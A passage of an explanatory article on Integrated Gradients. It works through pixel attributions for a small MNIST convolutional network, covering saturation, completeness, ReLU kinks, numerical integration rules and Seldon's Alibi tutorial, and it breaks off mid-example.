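# Integrated Gradients for Convolutional Networks: Attributing MNIST Digit Predictions to Pixels

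## What does it mean to trace a digit prediction back to pixels?

Integrated Gradients divides a neural network's output among the parts of its input, which are pixels when the network classifies images. It gives each pixel a signed number, called its attribution, which is the amount of the network's score it credits to that pixel. The attributions can be drawn as a heatmap, a coloured picture the same size as the image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on networks that classify photographs, grade eye scans, translate text and screen molecules.

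Tracing a prediction back to pixels could let a doctor check which part of a scan led to a network's diagnosis, or help a developer discover that a network relies on something irrelevant. People don't need help recognizing handwritten digits, but researchers still test explanation methods on them because the images are tiny, the networks train in minutes, and a person can easily compare a heatmap with the pen strokes.

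### The digits and the network

MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. Its makers assembled it by 1994 from forms filled in by American census workers and high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels and centred it in a frame of 28 × 28, so each image has 784 pixels, many of them empty margin. The digits are white on black, and each pixel is a single grey value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which most people divide by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1.

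A convolutional network turns these 784 numbers into ten scores, one per digit, through a chain of simple operations. *Integrated gradients for MNIST*, a tutorial from the software company Seldon, uses a typical small network. Its first operation is a convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products, plus a constant. The first layer has 64 filters, each 2 × 2. An invented filter with the weights −1 and 1 in each row and a constant of zero shows how this works. Over a patch whose left column is black (0) and right column is white (1), the sum is 2, while over the mirror image it is −2. The filter therefore reacts to the left edge of a white stroke. In a real network, training sets the weights.

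The network then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The 2 stays and the −2 becomes 0. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the height and width of the grid. The output still shows that an edge lies somewhere in the block, but not exactly where.

Seldon's network goes through this sequence twice, with 32 filters the second time, and ends up with 7 × 7 × 32 = 1,568 numbers. A dense layer forms 256 different weighted sums of all of them and applies ReLU again. A last layer combines the 256 results into ten numbers, the logits, which are the network's raw scores for the digits 0 to 9. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the ten logits z into probabilities by the rule

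p(c) = exp(z(c)) / (exp(z(0)) + exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(9))),

which makes them all positive and makes them sum to 1. With only three classes and the logits 2, 1 and 0, simple arithmetic gives softmax probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Seldon's network made six passes through the training images in about a minute and a half, judging by the times in the training log, and then classified 98.75% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Its layer sizes give a total of 412,778 trained weights and constants, and nobody can tell by reading them why the network gave a particular image a high score for the digit 7.

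### The gradient of a score

The oldest way to trace a prediction back to pixels is to use the gradient. Let F be the target score, one chosen output of the network. The gradient of F with respect to pixel i, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and the other 783 stay fixed. If the gradient is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Deep-learning software computes all 784 gradients in a single backward sweep through the network. Training uses the same kind of sweep to compute gradients with respect to the weights and then adjusts them, whereas explaining a prediction leaves the weights fixed.

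A logit's gradient depends on the image, because ReLU and max-pooling make the logit a piecewise linear function of the pixels. As long as the image changes so little that no ReLU switches on or off and no pooling block selects a different maximum, the logit changes exactly as a weighted sum of the pixels would, with the gradient as the weights. Beyond that range, the weights jump to other values.

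In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues proposed displaying the gradient as an image, called a saliency map, which textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still cover. It shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, usually without its sign. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) object that without the sign, a pixel that counts as evidence for a 7 looks the same as one that counts against it. A related method, gradient × input, keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Its inventors wanted sharper images and got them, but Ancona and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the input image itself. This is a concern on MNIST because every black pixel has the value 0 and so gets an attribution of exactly 0, whatever the network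 does with it, which makes the digit's outline appear almost automatically.

### Dividing one score among 784 pixels

Sundararajan and colleagues call the task of tracing a prediction back to its inputs the attribution problem. Given a function F that represents the network, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a reference input x', called the baseline, an attribution is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). For an MNIST digit, n is 784, the number of pixels in the image.

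Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline in this definition by the way people assign blame. To call something a cause, people compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Because a network cannot run on an image with a pixel missing, Sundararajan and colleagues represent absence with one complete reference image, such as an all-black one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and argue that every method of this family needs a reference point, whether or not its users state one. Most of these methods then divide up the difference F(x) − F(x'). If the score for 7 were 0.98 on the digit and 0.08 on the baseline (invented numbers), the method would divide 0.90 among the 784 pixels. Researchers disagree about how to choose the reference image.

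The definition concerns only the network. If a network had learned to recognise sevens by a speck of dirt in the corner, a correct attribution would credit the speck. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world, which would require further assumptions about how the data were generated.

### A small change, or the pixel's absence?

Much confusion about heatmaps comes from mixing up a pixel's gradient with its attribution. The gradient measures how a small change in the pixel would affect the score, while attribution measures what the pixel contributed compared with its absence.

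Ancona and colleagues separate them with an example about money. A linear model predicts a person's total capital C in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂.

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so someone deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much. Now suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The total is $115,000, with $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which doesn't match its own total.) The first investment contributed more to the total even though the second has the larger gradient, and both rankings are correct.

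| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Gradient: gain per extra dollar | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution compared with investing nothing | $105,000 | $10,000 |

Ancona and colleagues call the answer to the small-change question local attribution and the answer to the absence question global attribution. The word "global" is a little misleading, because both answers concern a single input. Finding the smallest alteration that makes a network misread a digit requires the gradient, which people use to construct adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly so that a network gets them wrong. To explain the score that the network actually gave, we need the comparison with absence.

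On digits too, a pixel's gradient can differ from its contribution to the prediction. The gradient at a black pixel in the middle of a 0 may well be large and negative, because a white dot in the hole would make the image less like a 0. A saliency map would then show a bright spot there. But if black counts as absent, the pixel is already absent, and its contribution relative to an all-black image is zero.

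In the money example, each investment's contribution is its gradient times the amount invested, which is gradient × input with a baseline of zero. This works because the model is linear, so every dollar in an investment earns the same return. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners have long inspected linear models by multiplying coefficients and feature values, and they call gradient × input a reasonable starting point for deep networks.

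### Where the gradient goes flat

It is only a starting point because a network's response to a pixel need not be the same all the way. Sundararajan and colleagues give the smallest possible counterexample, a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 2. The values are easy to check by hand.

| x | ReLU(1 − x) | f(x) | Gradient at x |
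|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, x = 2. Since x is the only variable, it must be responsible for the whole rise. But the function stops rising at x = 1 and is flat from there on, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero, and gradient × input gives 2 × 0 = 0. A gradient taken on the flat part contains no information about the rise before it. This condition, in which small changes to the input no longer change the score, is called saturation.

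Softmax probabilities also saturate, even without ReLUs. With two classes whose logits differ by 10, the leading class has a probability of 0.99995, and raising its logit by 1 increases that probability by only about 0.00003. The gradient of the probability therefore shrinks as the network becomes more certain of a digit. Consistent with this, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, found saliency maps close to zero on correctly classified handwritten zeros.

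A blank saliency map is therefore easy to misread. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish three situations that produce a zero gradient: the function may not depend on a feature anywhere, it may be constant in that feature throughout some neighbourhood of the input, or its derivative may merely be zero at the input itself. Each condition implies the next, but not the reverse. For example, the function f has a flat neighbourhood at x = 2, since it equals 1 for every x above 1, but it still depends on x.

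Switching each pixel to black in turn and recording how far the score falls requires no gradients and is practical for 784 pixels, but it also suffers from saturation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels in a thick stroke give the score g = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is the earlier function applied to their sum. When both pixels are white, g is 1. Switching off either one leaves g at 1, so each pixel on its own seems to have contributed nothing, even though switching off both lowers g to 0. Ancona and colleagues report a similar effect in real networks, where the result of such deletion depends strongly on how many features one removes at a time.

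Taking the gradient at the baseline instead of at the input does not give the right answer in the one-variable example either. At x = 0 the gradient is 1, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 predicts a rise of 2, twice the actual rise. The actual rise is smaller because the function bends at x = 1, between the two endpoints, and the gradient at either endpoint does not reflect that bend.

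## How does Integrated Gradients give each pixel a score?

The gradient at one image cannot account for a target score that changes nonlinearly between the baseline x' and the input x. Integrated Gradients therefore averages the gradient of the target score with respect to each pixel over all the images on the straight line from x' to x. A pixel's attribution is this average multiplied by the change in the pixel's value from x' to x.

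### The formula

Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of pixel i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ dα.

The image x' + α(x − x') lies on the straight-line path from the baseline x', at α = 0, to the digit x, at α = 1. With an all-black baseline, every x'ᵢ is zero, so the image at α is αx, the same digit with every pixel's brightness multiplied by α. At α = 0.3, a pixel whose final brightness is 1 has brightness 0.3, and one whose final brightness is 0.5 has brightness 0.15.

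The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is pixel i's gradient in that dimmed image. Computing it requires running the network on the dimmed image and then doing the backward sweep. The integral adds up these gradients as α goes from 0 to 1. Because that interval has length 1, the result is the average gradient along the path.

The factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) is the pixel's total change from the baseline. A gradient measures the change in score per unit of brightness, so multiplying it by a change in brightness gives a value in units of score. If a pixel is brighter than its baseline value, its attribution has the same sign as its average gradient.

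The formula works on both saturating examples where the simpler methods failed. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), as x goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full increase in f. For the two stroke pixels in g = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the same calculation gives each pixel a score of 0.5, even though switching off either one alone had no effect.

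*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article, describes the accumulated values as showing which pixels most increased the network's output as they scaled up along the path. In its plots for Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the output for the correct class rose at small values of α and then flattened, and the large gradients also occurred at small α. Most of the credit in such a heatmap therefore comes from images much darker than the photograph. The same mechanism applies to a small digit network, though its output may flatten earlier or later.

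### Deriving it from the chain rule

The formula may look arbitrary, but it falls out of asking how fast the score changes along the path. Write the score as a function of α alone:

g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')).

Now increase α by a small amount, say 0.01. Pixel i moves by 0.01 × (xᵢ − x'ᵢ), and this changes the score by roughly the pixel's gradient times that movement. The other pixels move as well, and for small movements their effects add. The chain rule states this exactly:

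g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ.

The sum has one term per pixel, 784 for an MNIST digit. Each term is the rate at which the change in that pixel raises or lowers the score at a given point on the path. Integrating pixel i's term from α = 0 to α = 1 gives its total contribution to the change in score, IGᵢ. The pixel's difference from the baseline appears in the formula because it is the rate at which the pixel's value changes with α, and it can come out of the integral because it does not depend on α.

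Completeness follows in two lines. Adding up the attributions of all the pixels puts the sum back together:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ g'(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x').

The middle step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which integrating a rate of change gives the total change. The attributions therefore add up to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, which equals the input's score only if the baseline's score is zero.

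Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the method is comprehensive in its accounting, but it's a fairly weak check on the heatmap. Giving every pixel 1/784 of the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline would also satisfy it, but the heatmap would be uniform. How the difference is divided among the pixels depends on the gradients and the path.

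### Four pixels worked by hand

A network with four pixels is small enough to check every number. Let

s = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 3x₄ and F = 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

This example uses an invented network and invented numbers. The input has four pixels, (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and the baseline is black, (0, 0, 0, 0). The first two pixels count in favour of the class and the other two count against it. F rises with s until s reaches 1, and F stays at 1 for any larger s.

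At the input, s = 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 2, so F = 1. At the baseline, s = 0 and F = 0, so the attributions must sum to 1. Along the path, every pixel is α times its final value, so s = 2α. The score F saturates when s reaches 1, at α = 0.5. The gradients are the weights 2, 1, −1 and −3 before that point and all zero after it.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient for α below 0.5 | Gradient for α above 0.5 | Average gradient | Attribution |
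|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The attributions sum to 1 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 = 1, as completeness requires. The gradient at the input is zero for all four pixels, so a saliency map and gradient × input would both be blank.

The third pixel's attribution is negative because the pixel kept s lower while the score was still rising. Deleting the pixel would not reveal this, because the score is saturated and would stay at 1. When some attributions are negative, the positive ones can add up to more than the total (here, 1.25 against 1), so reading attributions as percentages of the score can mislead.

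Pixel 4 gets an attribution of zero because it is black in both the input and the baseline, which makes the factor (x₄ − x'₄) zero. Yet its average gradient, −1.5, is the largest in magnitude of the four, and lighting it fully would lower s to −1 and the score from 1 to −1, a bigger drop than any other change to a single pixel could cause. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel zero, just as gradient × input does. Black pixels can get nonzero attributions if the baseline is different.

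The gradient at the input misses pixel 4 for another reason. The score is far enough into its flat part that pixel 4 can brighten to a third before the score starts to fall.

Suppose pixel 4 is faintly lit, at 0.1. Then s at the input is 1.7, and the score is still 1. Along the path s = 1.7α, so the score saturates later, at about α = 0.59. The attributions become roughly 1.18, 0.29, −0.29 and −0.18, which again sum to 1. Pixel 1's attribution rose from 1 to 1.18, although neither its brightness nor the score changed. A pixel's attribution depends on the whole image, because changing any pixel changes the path for all of them.

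### Kinks in the score

The proof of completeness assumed that F has a gradient along the path. A ReLU has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it, but no slope at zero. Max-pooling has the same problem where the two largest values tie. In the four-pixel example, the kink is at α = 0.5. A single point has no width, so whatever number the software uses for the gradient there adds nothing to the integral.

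The same reasoning works for a real convolutional network, though with many more kinks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur divide a straight line between two images into pieces on which the network is linear plus a constant. For convolution, ReLU, max-pooling and dense layers, the number of pieces is finite and every logit has a constant gradient on each piece. Over one piece, a logit changes by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times its change in value. Because the logit is continuous, these changes add up to F(x) − F(x') over the whole line, which proves completeness for a logit. A softmax probability is a smooth function of the logits, so applying the fundamental theorem of calculus to each piece proves completeness for it too.

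Real paths have many pieces. To compute the integral exactly from a black baseline, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed, on average, about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 gradients per image for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Sundararajan and colleagues state a more general condition, that F is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the points where it is not differentiable take up no volume in the space of images. Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not quite enough, for two reasons.

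Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Integrating the derivative would therefore give an attribution of 0 for a rise of 1. Lerma and Lucas exclude such functions by requiring F to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the score can never change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. Common networks meet this requirement.

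The other is that a path is a line, which takes up no volume either, so it can lie entirely inside the set of exceptional points. For example, if F = max(x₁, x₂), the baseline is black and the input is (1, 1), the two pixels are equal at every point of the path. The partial derivatives then exist nowhere on the path, and the formula has no value. Lerma and Lucas add the condition that F must be differentiable at almost every point of the path, and prove completeness under it.

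Ties of this kind can occur on digits. In Seldon's network, a 2 × 2 pooling window over the outputs of a 2 × 2 filter depends on a 3 × 3 block of pixels. If all nine pixels are equal, the four filter outputs are equal too, and with a black baseline they stay equal along the whole path. Most such blocks lie in the black margin, where ties are harmless because the pixels never change and get zero anyway. But a thick stroke can also contain nine equally bright pixels, and the software must then send the gradient to one tied position or share it among them. The total is the same either way because the tied values rise together. In the first pooling layer, the choice only changes how credit is divided within the 3 × 3 block.

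In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) smooth out the kinks by replacing every ReLU with the softplus function ln(1 + exp(kz))/k, which approaches ReLU as k grows. They prove that the smoothed network's attributions converge to those of the original, provided that almost all of the path avoids the exceptional points. The theorem doesn't cover the tied maximum, but smoothing still gives a sensible answer there. Since max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the softplus version has a gradient of 0.5 for each pixel at a tie, whatever k is, so each pixel gets 0.5. Another common remedy is to average the network's output over small random shifts of the input, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) does to extend its results to ReLU networks.

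Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that with kinked functions such as ReLU or max, a tiny change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the attributions. Suppose the score is the maximum of two pixels. For the input (1, 0.99), pixel 1 is larger all along the path, so it gets an attribution of 1 and pixel 2 gets 0. For (0.99, 1), the attributions are swapped, although the images are almost identical and the score is still 1. This cannot happen if the gradient changes gradually. For pixels between 0 and 1, Lundstrom and colleagues bound the rate at which an attribution can change by M + L/2, where M is the largest size of the pixel's gradient and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient varies. Kinks don't affect the sum of the attributions, but they may give two nearly identical digits noticeably different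 heatmaps.

### How the gradient gets back through convolution and pooling

Each pixel in the four-pixel network had one weight, but a pixel in a convolutional network affects the score through many paths, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) sets out what the backward pass does at each kind of layer.

In a convolution, a filter with the weights −1 and 1 fits on a row of three pixels in two positions, giving the outputs y₁ = x₂ − x₁ and y₂ = x₃ − x₂. If the score's gradients with respect to these outputs are u₁ and u₂, its gradient with respect to the middle pixel is u₁ − u₂, because that pixel is multiplied by 1 in the first position and by −1 in the second. The backward pass therefore applies the weights in reverse order, which is why Simonyan and colleagues describe this step as a convolution with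 the flipped filter.

The first layer of Seldon's network has 64 filters of size 2 × 2, and each filter covers a pixel away from the border at four positions. The pixel's gradient is therefore a sum of 256 contributions, and it may be small because large positive and negative contributions cancel.

A ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if its input is positive and blocks it otherwise. Max-pooling passes the gradient back only to the position of the largest value in the window, and the other three positions get zero. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) calls the record of these largest-value positions "switches" and notes that they are specific to the input image. Every dimmed digit on the path therefore has its own set of open ReLUs and its own switches. A saliency map uses only the original digit's set, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over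 the whole path.

With a black baseline, a first-layer filter's output at position j is b + αcⱼ, where b is the filter's constant and cⱼ is the weighted sum of the original image's pixels under the filter. Its ReLU can switch at most once, at α = −b/cⱼ, if that value lies between 0 and 1. The gradient varies along this path only because of the network's constants. If they were all zero, no ReLU would switch after the start of the path, so each logit would be proportional to α and its Integrated Gradients attributions would equal gradient × input.

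The four positions in a first-layer pooling window share the same b, so the position with the largest cⱼ is the maximum along the whole path. In the second layer, the maximum can move to a different position because the first layer's ReLUs switch on at different points along the path.

In an invented example, a second-layer filter gives a weight of 0.5 to one first-layer pattern and 1.5 to another. Position A contains only the first pattern, whose response is α. Position B contains only the second, whose response is ReLU(α − 0.5) because it has a constant of −0.5. Both positions lie in the same pooling window.

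| α | Value at A: 0.5α | Value at B: 1.5 × ReLU(α − 0.5) | Output of the window | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | tie |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | B |

Sotoudeh and Thakur give a formula for the point where the lead changes. On a stretch where both values move in straight lines, let A go from Q_A to R_A and B from Q_B to R_B. They cross at the fraction

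(Q_B − Q_A) / ((R_A − Q_A) − (R_B − Q_B))

of the stretch. On the second half of the path, A goes from 0.25 to 0.5 and B from 0 to 0.75. The fraction is −0.25/−0.5 = 0.5, halfway through the second half, which is α = 0.75.

At the finished digit, B is larger than A, so the gradient there reaches only the pixels under B. Integrated Gradients credits the pixels under A with the rise in the window's output from 0 to 0.375, and the pixels under B with the rise from 0.375 to 0.75. B's rise from 0 to 0.375 adds nothing to the scores, because A was larger then and the window's output did not depend on B.

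## How is the heatmap of a real MNIST digit computed?

The formula for Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the infinitely many images on the straight-line path. Software approximates this by computing the gradient at a limited number of steps and taking a weighted average. Seldon's MNIST tutorial does this for ten test digits, using the company's Python library Alibi Explain.

### Ten digits in a notebook

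The tutorial is a notebook, a document that combines text, code and the code's output. The code scales the pixels to values between 0 and 1 and trains the small convolutional network described earlier. Training uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. The notebook drops 30% of the values after each pooling layer and 50% after the dense layer. Dropout is meant only for training and should be off during heatmap computation.

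The network ends in a softmax, so the target score here is a probability, although a logit could also serve as the target.

The notebook runs Integrated Gradients with the library's default settings of 50 steps placed by the Gauss–Legendre rule. The code takes the first ten test images, finds the digit with the highest probability for each, and passes those digits to the library as the targets. It specifies no baseline, so the library uses all-black images.

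The library returns six fields. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* shows how it fills each of them.

| Field | What it holds for the ten digits |
|---|---|
| X | The ten input images, with pixels between 0 and 1 |
| baselines | Ten all-black images |
| target | The class explained for each image, a number from 0 to 9 |
| predictions | The network's ten softmax probabilities for each image |
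| attributions | 784 signed numbers for each image |
| deltas | One signed number for each image, its completeness gap |

The library computes the delta by adding up an image's attributions and subtracting the change in the target score from the baseline to the input. In the earlier invented example, the score for 7 rose by 0.90, so attributions that summed to 0.89 would give a delta of −0.01. A positive delta means that the attributions add up to more than the change in score.

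The notebook prints the names of the fields but not the deltas, so readers cannot tell how accurate the attributions are. Anyone who runs the code can print the deltas with one more line.

The notebook ends with a figure of the test images at positions 0, 1 and 9, counting from 0, which are a 7, a 2 and a 9. Each digit has a row of four pictures: the original image, all its attributions, only the positive ones and only the negative ones. The three rows share one colour scale.

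### The algorithm and its cost

In pseudocode, the whole computation for one digit is short.

```
x  = digit / 255                 # 784 pixels between 0 and 1
x' = black image                 # 784 zeros
c  = class with the highest score for x
choose m positions α[k] and m weights w[k] that sum to 1

images[k]   = x' + α[k] · (x − x')           for k = 1 … m
grads[k]    = gradient of score c at images[k]    # run as a batch
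average     = w[1] · grads[1] + … + w[m] · grads[m]
attribution = (x − x') · average                  # pixel by pixel

gap = sum(attribution) − (score c at x − score c at x')
if the gap is too large, increase m and repeat
```

The class c stays the same for all the images on the path, even if the network would classify the dimmest ones differently.

Computing the gradients for a batch of images together is faster than computing them one at a time in a loop. The software takes the gradient of the sum of the images' target scores. Each score depends only on the pixels of its own image, so a single backward pass gives a separate gradient for every image.

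Each step requires one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The notebook also runs four forward passes per digit that aren't used to compute gradients. One finds the predicted class, two compute the scores at the input and the baseline for the delta, and one fills the predictions field.

| Method, for one digit | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
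| Saliency map | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, as in the notebook | 54 | 50 |
| Blackening each of the 784 pixels in turn | 785 | 0 |

Ten digits with 50 path images each make 500 images. The library processes them in batches of 100 by default, so the network runs forward and backward five times to compute all the gradients.

The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of pixels, which for photographs is a large advantage over deleting pixels one at a time. It does depend on the number of classes explained, so heatmaps for all ten digits would require ten backward passes per step, or 500 per image.

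### Where to put the steps

The approximation rule determines the position and weight of each step. The right-hand sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues give, divides the path into m equal intervals and takes the gradient at the end of each one, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Every gradient has a weight of 1/m. The midpoint rule uses the same intervals and weights but takes the gradient in the middle of each interval.

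The trapezoid rule averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval. Since neighbouring intervals share an end, m intervals need m + 1 gradients. A tutorial from TensorFlow, the machine-learning framework that Seldon's library runs on, uses this rule with 50 steps and so computes 51 gradients.

Gauss–Legendre places the steps unevenly, closer together near the two ends of the path, and generally gives them unequal weights. With two steps, the positions are about 0.21 and 0.79, and each has a weight of 0.5. The rule is popular because, with m steps, it integrates every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly.

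The four-pixel network from the previous section shows how the rules differ. Along its path, the score rises at a rate of 2 until α = 0.5 and then stays flat, for a total rise of 1. With ten steps, the right-hand sum uses a slope of 2 at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The step at 0.5 is exactly at the kink, where software normally gives a ReLU a slope of 0. The attributions therefore sum to 4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.80 instead of 1. With 50 steps, the slope is 2 at 24 of them, and the total is 24 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.96.

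The midpoint rule gives the exact answer with four steps. Two of them, at 0.125 and 0.375, lie on the rising part, so the total is 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1. The result is exact only because the kink happens to lie on the boundary between two intervals. With five steps, the middle one would fall on the kink and the total would be 0.80.

In a less convenient variant, pixel 4 is faintly lit, at 0.1. The score then rises at a rate of 1.7 and flattens at α ≈ 0.588. The table gives the hand-calculated sum of the attributions for both versions. The correct sum is always 1.

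| Rule | Pixel 4 black, 10 steps | Pixel 4 black, 50 steps | Pixel 4 at 0.1, 10 steps | Pixel 4 at 0.1, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand sum | 0.800 | 0.960 | 0.850 | 0.986 |
| Midpoint | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 0.986 |
| Trapezoid (11 and 51 gradients) | 0.900 | 0.980 | 0.935 | 1.003 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.101 | 1.008 |

With ten steps and a faint pixel 4, Gauss–Legendre overshoots by 10%, much more than the midpoint rule. Its accuracy guarantee applies to polynomials, and this gradient isn't one because it drops suddenly from 1.7 to 0. One of the steps lies at α ≈ 0.574, just before the drop, and has a weight of almost 0.15.

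A single large kink is an extreme case, though, because the gradient of a real network usually changes in many small jumps, each of which matters less. Captum, a similar library for PyTorch, also uses Gauss–Legendre by default. According to its *Integrated Gradients* documentation, this method "approximates the fastest".

A network can also be designed so that the guarantee applies. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for graph data that uses squares in place of ReLUs. Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so with three blocks the gradient along the path has degree at most 7, and four Gauss–Legendre steps give the exact attributions, apart from rounding. The guarantee covers logits but not softmax probabilities, since softmax is not a polynomial. It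 doesn't apply to Seldon's network, because that network uses ReLUs and max-pooling.

The trapezoid rule in Seldon's library has a small flaw. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, a module copied from Captum, spreads the rule's n steps from 0 to 1 and gives each a weight of 1/n, or half that at the two ends, so the weights add up to (n − 1)/n instead of 1. With 50 steps, every attribution in a purely linear model would be 2% too small, although a correct trapezoid rule would be exact. The notebook avoids the problem by using Gauss–Legendre, whose weights add up to 1.

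### How many steps?

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to approximately the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and using more steps if they don't. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was highly nonlinear.

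The number of steps needed depends on the network, the image and the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses 500 evenly spaced points, and according to TensorFlow's tutorial, an accurate result may take thousands. The tutorial uses 240 steps for a photograph of a fireboat and 55 for one of a panda, with the same network. Fifty steps is a reasonable place to start on MNIST, but it may not be enough for an accurate result.

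*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests judging whether the gap is small enough by comparing it with the size of the output. A delta of 0.01 would be about 1% of a 0.90 rise in probability, but half of a 0.02 rise. The code in Captum's *Showcases integrated gradients on CIFAR10 dataset* prints a delta of 0.0243 but not the change in the score, so readers can't tell whether the gap is 1% or 20% of that change.

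One can place the steps better instead of adding more. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) measured how quickly the gradient changes along the path for 200 photographs, then put more steps where it changes fastest. They did this once for the network, InceptionV3, and reused the positions for about 40,000 other photographs. With a black baseline, the gradient changed fastest at about a tenth of the image's full brightness. The table shows their average completeness gaps as a share of the change in the score.

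| Steps | Evenly spaced | Optimized positions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Placing the steps unevenly helps a lot when there are few of them but hardly at all when there are 128. Even with 128 steps, the average gap is above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. These results are for large photographs and a much deeper network, so the step numbers do not carry over to MNIST. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also places steps unevenly, but for its own variant of the method, and reports that uneven steps made only a minor difference to ordinary Integrated Gradients.

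Another option is to use more steps only for the difficult cases. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the outputs of language models, compares one input with 128 different baselines, using 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradients, 28% of the 262,144 needed to use 2,048 steps for every baseline. The count leaves out the preliminary runs and checks, so the actual saving is smaller. The same idea works for digits. All of them can be run with 50 steps, and only those with large deltas repeated with more.

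### When the sum is right and the pixels are wrong

The completeness gap measures the error in the sum of a heatmap's 784 attributions, not the error in each one. If one pixel's attribution is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the errors cancel and the gap is zero. Swain and Singhi point this out about their own measure and note that it gives only a lower bound on the true error.

The gap can even be zero at every number of steps. Take an invented network with two pixels,

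F = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.3),

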